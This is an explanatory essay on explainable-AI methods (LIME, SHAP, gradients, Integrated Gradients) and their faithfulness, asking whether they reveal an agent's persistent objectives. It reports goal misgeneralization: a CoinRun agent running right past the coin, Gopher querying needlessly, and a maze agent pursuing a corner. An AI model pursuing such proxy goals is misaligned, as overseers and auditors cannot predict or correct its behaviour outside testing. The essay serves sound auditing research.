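# Whether Explanations of Single Decisions Can Reveal an AI System's Persistent Objectives

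## What is a local explanation, and what is a persistent objective?

Deep neural networks are, in practice, black boxes. Anyone can see what goes in and what comes out, but the computation in between uses thousands or even billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can follow it by reading them. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such models understandable. Its most popular methods give post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's output without changing the model. For example, a hospital might use a trained classifier to label a photograph of a mole "malignant", then use a second program to find out which parts of the photograph mattered.

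*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) divides these methods into local and global ones. A local explanation covers the model's output for one input, such as the verdict on that photograph, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. For instance, a partial dependence plot might show how predicted risk changes with a patient's age across an entire dataset.

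Many local explanations rely on a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds one by querying the complex model on altered copies of the input. For a rejected loan application, the result might be a short weighted sum in which income and existing debt account for the rejection. That sum would hold only for similar applicants. An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces attributions by dividing up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If a model values a house at $40,000 above average, SHAP might assign $30,000 of that to the location and $10,000 to the garden. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heat map over an image.

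Critics object that these methods only approximate what the model computes. Hatherley and colleagues agree but argue that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how changing the input would change the output. This dispute is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Even if every local explanation were perfectly faithful, a separate difficulty would arise when a model does more than label photographs.

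### Agents and the CoinRun experiment

An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it faces next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. CoinRun, a simple platform video game, is useful for introducing the vocabulary. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes the aim of every level as collecting a single coin at the end, beyond a series of obstacles. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

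An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In CoinRun, the policy takes in the current frame and gives a probability for each move, such as "right" or "jump". The reward function assigns the score that training pushes the agent to maximise over time, here a fixed bonus for touching the coin. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and results in one run, from the left edge of a level to the coin or the agent's death. Many agents also have a value function, or critic, which estimates future reward from the current frame. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied attribution to the critic of a CoinRun agent to produce local explanations, each showing how coins, enemies and buzzsaws raised or lowered the critic's estimate in a single frame.

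A persistent objective, by contrast, is an outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps serving across many situations, including ones unlike its training. The best-known demonstration that an agent can acquire the wrong objective dates from 2021–22. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, always with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and ran to the far right, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way but often running past it.

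The agent kept its skill in the new levels but missed the coin, and Koch and colleagues counted this failure separately from dying or getting stuck, which would show a loss of skill. They also trained further agents with the coin displaced in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the training levels. The more often the coin was displaced in training, the less often the agent skipped it in the test, and displacing it in just 2 per cent of levels cut that failure to roughly a third. This kind of agent could therefore learn to pursue the coin, but in the original training the coin was always at the end of the level.

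"Get to the end of the level" was only a first guess at what the agent had learned. In a version of the work published in 2022, the team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team then tested the agent on levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so a policy that matched the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached it. "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "reach the end wall". The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they are two outputs of a single network.

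This fault is usually called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it roughly as a case where a system in a new situation can still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. This can happen even when the training feedback is entirely correct, as the reward was in CoinRun. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the developers' own statement of the goal is faulty, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains.

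The same fault has appeared in a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, in which the computer prompts the user for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fitted the goal of querying the user at least once. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contains a theorem on how this can happen. If situations that separate the true goal from a proxy are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy loses almost no reward on average, so training for high average reward may leave it in place.

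### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has three meanings, so the CoinRun agent's objective could defensibly be called the coin, the far right, or whatever the network represents internally as its target. Much of the vocabulary for these meanings comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

The base objective is the criterion that training used to select the model, which in CoinRun is the reward for the coin. The reward function's code and the training records can establish the base objective conclusively and still predict very little about the model's behaviour. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, once training ends, the model's actions depend only on the trained network and no longer on the base objective. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward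 value, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences among behaviours that the whole reward function expresses.

The behavioural objective is the goal that best predicts what the agent does. Anything, even the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, can count as pursuing the goal of behaving exactly as it behaves, so Koch and colleagues attribute a goal only where doing so helps to predict behaviour. The relevant evidence is how the agent behaves in new situations, especially those where the candidate goals call for different actions. Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe an experiment in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old location, that is evidence that it was pursuing a goal rather than following a habit.

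Koch and colleagues also quantified the difference between having a wrong goal and having no goal. In a small grid world, they compared how probable a trajectory was if the agent was heading for some target with how probable it was if the agent was a fixed device reacting to whatever lay in front of it. They assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a trajectory leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start.

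Recent work suggests that behavioural objectives can be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had a single target, but most had two different targets in succession. Each agent was then offered all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of them new to it. Although nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects, a single score per object, fitted to part of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, so the most recent reward function is a poor guide to what such an agent will pursue.

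Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of this measures an objective fact. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any for a mouse that wants cheese, so its behaviour cannot show whether it was after cheese. If the mouse does reach some cheese, it may have been after that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and the goal can be subdivided indefinitely. They conclude that a claim about goals describes only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong for CoinRun, where an agent seeking the coin would take a plainly different path from one seeking the far right. The worry about subdivision is more convincing. The permeable wall test distinguished "reach the end" from "move right", and a further test might well subdivide "move right".

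An internal goal representation is a state inside the model that stands for a target and causally steers actions towards it. Establishing that a model has one requires changing that state and checking whether the actions change as predicted, because observing behaviour alone is not enough. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on a maze agent from the same project as the CoinRun agent, trained with cheese always in the top-right region. Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing that activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Raising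 a single one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot.

This is good causal evidence, but only for part of the mechanism. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The agent also had no single target, going for the cheese in some mazes and the top-right corner in others. Three measurements of distance predicted which it would choose with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing cheese. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term mesa-objective for a criterion that a model uses while searching internally among possible outputs or plans, and the evidence from the cheese channels doesn't show such a search. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization without requiring any internal representation.

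Internal evidence can also correct a conclusion drawn from behaviour. An agent may miss its target because it is mistaken about the maze's layout, and an observer would then wrongly conclude that it had no such target. To account for this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map of the surroundings from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and checks the model's moves against both that map and the real grid.

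### What one explained jump leaves open

Suppose the CoinRun agent is on the last platform of an ordinary level, with a gap ahead and the coin beyond it, near the end wall. The policy outputs "jump". A faithful explanation might identify the edge of the gap, the wall and the coin as influences on that output. But an agent pursuing the coin and an agent heading for the end of the level would both jump here. Even strong attribution to the coin would not show which objective the agent has, since the coin was a reliable landmark for the end of the level in training. Koch and colleagues faced this problem when they drew attribution maps for their critic. The end wall was prominent and the coin only occasionally so, and they concluded that the wall appeared to matter more. From the maps alone, they could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

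The difference matters to auditors because an audit has to support predictions about untested situations. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to goal modification among the possible sources of systemic risk, and lists a lack of explainability separately. It also requires external validity, meaning that test results must be a usable proxy for behaviour outside the test environment. An audit of the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels would have found that it was good at collecting coins. Explanations of its jumps might have raised a suspicion about the wall, but confirming that suspicion required moving the coin. Under the code, evaluators should get suitable access to a model's activations and gradients, which are used for attributions and for interventions like the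 one on the cheese channels. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and evaluators have to divide that time between explaining outputs and building situations in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

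## How are local surrogate and attribution explanations computed?

An auditor who wants to explain one of the CoinRun agent's moves can choose from half a dozen standard algorithms. These can disagree even about a model small enough to work out by hand, so it helps to start with one. Suppose that an agent's score for moving right is

f = 2a + ab

where a is 1 if there is a coin ahead and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the path is clear and 0 if not. In the frame that the auditor wants to explain, both are 1 and the score is 3. The baseline, the reference input against which a method measures contributions, is a frame with neither, which scores 0. A coin behind an obstacle scores 2, and a clear path with no coin scores 0.

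So the coin is worth 2 by itself, the clear path is worth nothing by itself, and having both adds an extra 1. With this baseline, every algorithm below credits the 2 to the coin, but they differ in how they treat the extra 1.

### Removing parts of the input

The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of a photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. The attribution to part i is

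f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

which is the drop in the output when that part alone disappears. Removing the coin takes the score from 3 to 0, so the coin gets 3. Blocking the path takes it from 3 to 2, so the clear path gets 1. These add up to 4, more than the whole score, because the extra 1 vanishes whichever part goes and occlusion counts it both times.

LIME removes many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

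1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing random subsets of the parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that uses at most K of the parts to the recorded outputs.

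The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of 1s and 0s marking which parts it kept, g is the linear model, D is distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. To keep the model short, LIME first selects K parts with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The weight on a part estimates how much its presence changes the output, averaged over the neighbourhood.

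LIME can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. In the message they examined, LIME gave large weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

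The coin-and-path model has only four possible copies, so no sampling is needed. If all four count equally, the coin's weight is the average score with a coin (2.5) minus the average without one (0), which is 2.5. The clear path's weight is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The fitted model also has a constant term of −0.25, so it predicts 2.75 for the original frame instead of 3. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model reproduces the outputs on the altered copies, a simple measure of faithfulness.

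SHAP starts from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are known. Add the parts one at a time, note how much each one changes v, and average over every possible order. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, this gives part i the attribution

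φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, s is the number of parts in S, and d is the total number of parts. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The averaging matters because a part's contribution can depend heavily on which other parts are already present. In a tutorial example from Zhou's *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2023), a sentiment model scores an empty sentence 0.49 and the single word "beautiful" 0.90, so the word adds 0.41. Adding it to "It's good and" raises the score only from 0.89 to 0.95.

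For the agent, the coin adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. The clear path adds 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 3, the difference between the explained score and the baseline score. This property is called completeness.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies completeness and three other properties. A part that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each. In the example, the term 2a depends only on the coin, so the coin gets all of it. The coin and the clear path are interchangeable in ab, so each gets half of the extra 1.

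Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's returns exact Shapley values if the closeness weights are replaced with a particular set of weights. These are infinite for the complete input and the empty one, so the linear model must match the original output on both, which removes the −0.25 error. The equally weighted fit gave the Shapley values only because the example has two parts. For a product of three parts, abc, it would give each part 1/4, while the Shapley value is 1/3.

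Exact calculation requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of parts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), this is generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, and practical versions of SHAP use sampling or shortcuts for particular types of model.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Most networks can't run with part of their input missing, so SHAP needs a definition of v(S). The observational version averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the known parts:

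v(S) = E[f(X), given that X matches x on S]

The interventional version keeps the known parts fixed and fills in the rest from randomly chosen inputs, whether or not the combination is realistic:

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]

Suppose that half of all frames have both a coin and a clear path, and the other half have neither. The baseline is now the average score, 1.5, which leaves 1.5 to divide between the two features. The interventional version gives 1.25 to the coin and 0.25 to the clear path. The observational version gives them 0.75 each, because in these data a clear path always comes with a coin and so is just as informative.

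*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model outputs its first input and ignores its second. Observational Shapley values still credit the second input whenever the two are correlated. In the original CoinRun levels, where the coin always stood at the far right, they could likewise credit the coin with influencing an agent that ignored it.

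The interventional version avoids that mistake, but it has to query the model on a coin behind an obstacle, a frame that never occurs in these data. Training did not directly constrain the model's output there. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement in which some researchers recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose and others object to its unrealistic inputs. The interventional version seems the better choice for finding out what a network uses, provided the auditor checks how unrealistic the queries are.

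### Using gradients

With access to the network's parameters, an auditor can calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input without removing anything. The plain gradient method, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, takes the derivative

∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input x

The derivative with respect to part i is the rate at which the output changes as part i changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drew their magnitudes as a saliency map, using the largest magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel, so their maps do not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

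If a and b can take values between 0 and 1, the gradient for the coin is 2 + b, which is 3 in this frame, and the gradient for the clear path is a, which is 1. These equal the occlusion numbers only because f changes linearly when either a or b varies alone. When a function curves, the two methods can give very different results. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1, so the gradient there makes x look almost irrelevant even though it is the model's only input.

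Gradients of deep networks also tend to be noisy. Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, therefore averaged the maps of n copies of the image, each with different random noise added:

(1/n) Σ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

The result is the average sensitivity in a small region around the input. The usual σ is 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).

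In the example, positive and negative noise cancel, so the expected answer is still 3 and 1. But in half of the noisy copies, the path is more than fully clear, which is not a legal value. If the auditor draws only legal values, spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the answer falls to 2.9 and 0.9. The same problem arises with real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the resulting noise by the probability of drawing an out-of-range value, and reports levels as high as 12.6 per cent.

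Integrated Gradients deals with the flat-curve problem by taking gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along a straight line between them, and the factor in front is the change in part i from baseline to input. Their product is the portion of the total change in output that comes from changing part i along this line. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

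At a fraction α of the way along the line, the coin and the clear path both equal α, so their gradients are 2 + α and α. These average 2.5 and 0.5 over the line, which add up to 3, as completeness requires, because adding up the slope along any route gives the total change in the output. For the flattening curve, the method returns the full 0.993.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | Coin | Clear path | Sum |
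|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, unrestricted noise | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Occlusion and the gradient vary one part while holding the other fixed, so they credit the full extra 1 to each part. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients account for the total change from the baseline, so they split the extra 1 between the two parts. Without the product term, the methods would agree. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that LIME and SHAP have been proven to recover the coefficients of linear models.

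Completeness doesn't determine a single right answer either. Starting from the baseline, adding the coin and then clearing the path gives 2 for the coin and 1 for the path. Clearing the path first gives 0 for the path and 3 for the coin. Both pairs of values add up to 3, and the Shapley values are the averages for each feature.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

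### Choices that change the result

The choice of baseline has the largest effect in the example. If the auditor replaces the empty baseline frame with one showing a coin behind an obstacle, the baseline score becomes 2. Only the path differs between this baseline and the frame being explained, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the clear path 1 and the coin 0. If the baseline has a clear path but no coin, the coin gets 3 and the path 0. Although the model and the frame being explained stay the same, the coin's attribution is 2.5, 0 or 3 depending on whether the auditor asks why the score is higher than in an empty frame, one with a blocked path to the coin, or one with a clear path but no coin.

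If the baseline for an image is black, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred or average image as the baseline, and cite evidence that switching between a zero baseline and an average one can reverse the sign of most attributions.

LIME's fitted weights also depend on the neighbourhood. If a copy with one part missing counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both missing counts a sixteenth, the fitted weights are 2.8 and 0.8. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 3 and 1, the same as occlusion. The limit on the number of parts, K, can hide an influence entirely. With K = 1, LIME would include the coin and omit the path.

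The type of perturbation limits what an explanation can reveal. An occluding square large enough to cover both the coin and the path would give a single drop of 3 that couldn't be divided between them. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches could never explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't in any particular patch.

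### What is there to explain about an agent?

A classifier's user normally wants to explain the label it gave. With an agent, it is less obvious which output to explain. Suppose the agent can only move right or jump, and its score for jumping is 2a. A coin then raises both scores by 2. The difference between the scores is ab, which has Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5.

Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives a similar answer. The agent moves right with probability 0.73 when there is a coin and a clear path, and 0.5 in every other case, so the coin and the clear path each get about 0.12. They get equal credit for the choice, even though the coin gets five times as much credit for the score. An auditor who looked only at the score for moving right would overestimate the coin's role in the decision. SARFA, a saliency method designed for agents, tries to isolate what favours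 one action over the others.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things Shapley values can explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. For behaviour, v(S) is the probability of the chosen action when the agent knows only the features S of its situation. For outcomes, v(S) is the expected return (total future reward) if the agent chooses its present action with only that knowledge but acts normally everywhere else. For predictions, v(S) is the average estimate of future reward given S, with the agent's behaviour unchanged.

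These can differ. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a road sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. The car follows the direction and turns right, but the route to the left is equally short. The direction therefore influences the car's behaviour without affecting the length of its journey. The distance doesn't influence the car's behaviour, but it helps predict how long the journey will take.

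Even the explanation of behaviour depends on an assumption about missing information. Beechey and colleagues imagine two cars that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. If the direction is hidden, one car chooses at random, while the other still turns right if it can see the distance. For the first car, the direction gets an attribution of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For the second, each gets 0.25.

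These calculations also require a lot of computation. An exact explanation requires averaging over every state of the environment for every subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the results instead.

None of these quantities is the agent's objective. An action's probability, or its advantage over another action, concerns one choice in one situation. An estimate of future reward belongs to the critic, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey and colleagues, stresses that attributions for a value function explain its predictions, not how well the agent performs. Since the CoinRun agent's critic and policy had learned different proxies, even a perfectly faithful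 explanation of the critic would not have shown what the policy was pursuing. Expected return counts the reward that the developers defined, so for the CoinRun agent it would measure success at collecting coins, which the agent was not pursuing.

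## How is the faithfulness of a local explanation measured?

In the coin-and-path example, the standard algorithms gave the clear path either 0.5 or 1. On real models, they disagree much more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained the same predictions with six methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of that input. Their simplest measure of agreement between explanations A and B is the share of top features that they have in common:

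|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

A stricter version counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 with k = 11, so they typically gave at most about one word the same rank. For photographs, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

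The team interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between explanation methods at work. In a separate survey of 25 people, participants often trusted whichever method had the better theory or the more recent paper, or picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness.

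Comparing explanations with each other doesn't show whether they are right. Occlusion and Shapley values can differ and both be correct, because they answer different questions, and explanations that agree can still be wrong. It therefore makes sense to measure faithfulness, but researchers have proposed many measures, which also give conflicting results.

### What faithfulness is not

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A saliency map that outlines a bird looks convincing whether or not the classifier used the bird. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need one. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested three language models and found no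 detectable correlation between how well an attribution matched the words people had marked as important and how well it did on a faithfulness test. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

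A third property is stability, which means that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. LIME can give different explanations even for the same input. *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, a set of lecture slides by Slack (2022), shows its explanation of one input changing when it uses 2,000 altered copies instead of 200. Stability and faithfulness need separate tests, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but tell the user nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, showed that the right amount of smoothing can improve both, so an auditor need not sacrifice one for the other.

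An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. In simulated data with known linear effects, the explanations often failed to match those effects, sometimes even in sign. One reason is that SHAP measures how a feature's difference from its average changes the model's output. Even if higher income helps applicants, SHAP will give a below-average income a negative attribution, which is correct about the output but misleading about the effect of income.

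### Removing what the explanation highlights

The most common tests remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and check how far the output falls. To draw a deletion curve, the auditor removes the top-ranked part, records the model's score for the original output, removes the next part, and continues. A small area under the curve is good, because it means that the score collapsed early. An insertion curve starts from a blurred or empty input and restores the top-ranked parts first, so there a large area is good. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the falls over L steps of removal:

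(1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k parts)], for k from 0 to L

In the frame with a coin and a clear path, removing the coin first takes the score from 3 to 0, where it stays. Removing the path first takes it from 3 to 2 and then to 0. The deletion curve therefore correctly favours an explanation that ranks the coin first. But all the methods in the earlier table ranked the coin first, so they would get the same deletion score despite their different attributions, because the curve depends only on the ranking.

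Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, test a selected set of words, R:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness shows that the output depended on the selected words. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it shows that those words alone produce nearly the same output. The two scores can conflict. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation that selects only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible here, because "brilliant" keeps the verdict positive when "superb" is removed.

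Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, does take account of the sizes. The auditor draws a random change I, uses the attributions φ to predict how far the output will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

infidelity = E[(Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

An infidelity of zero means that the attributions predicted the effect of every tested change exactly. The result depends on which changes the auditor tests. If the auditor removes either the coin or the path, with equal probability, the score falls by 3 or by 1, exactly as occlusion's attributions predict, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values, 2.5 and 0.5, are wrong by 0.5 each time, which is squared to give an infidelity of 0.25. Now suppose that the auditor removes both in a third of the tests. The score then falls by 3, which the Shapley values predict correctly, while occlusion predicts 4. The Shapley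 values now have the lower infidelity, 0.17 against 0.33.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model with four features for which a different explanation scores best on each of three measures. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the selected set is the two features with the highest attributions in each explanation.

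| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of attributions is ambiguous, not that any of these measures is mistaken. The list might mean that the output depends on the top features, that the top features are enough to produce the output, or that removing each feature will lower the score by a stated amount. The auditor has to decide which claim matters before choosing a test.

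In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods for selecting them. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Because these baselines differ, the two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't rescue a measure that fails to test its own claim properly.

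 Removal tests have a problem of that kind.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting words or greying out image patches produces inputs unlike anything in training. The model's output may then fall because the input is strange, regardless of how much the removed part contributed.

Basu and Chakraborty address this by changing the usual test in two ways. They compare each explanation's top 20 per cent of words with 50 random selections of the same size, and they repeat the test with a different way of removing the other words. In their worked example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". When they delete the other words, this selection preserves the output better than 92 per cent of random selections. When they instead replace the other words with words from other reviews, it does better than 68 per cent.

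The test covered seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English tasks. The explanations came from gradients or from attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. The gap between the deletion and replacement results was largest for Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention-based explanations beat 86.4 per cent of random selections under deletion but only 42.6 per cent under replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 per cent, which is much better evidence of faithfulness.

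When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than choosing words at random. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. A conventional benchmark would have reported a raw score for each explanation without showing that random words did better.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered changes of that kind. A test that deletes words therefore can't establish faithfulness for a model that never trained on text with missing words, however well the attributions score.

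### Removing and retraining

Another solution is to train a new model on the altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Remove a fixed percentage of the top-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
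4. Repeat the training five times for each method and percentage.

Because the new model is familiar with blank pixels, a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels carried information about the label. Some popular methods do badly on this test. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when the pixels to remove were selected using Integrated Gradients or a version of SHAP, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

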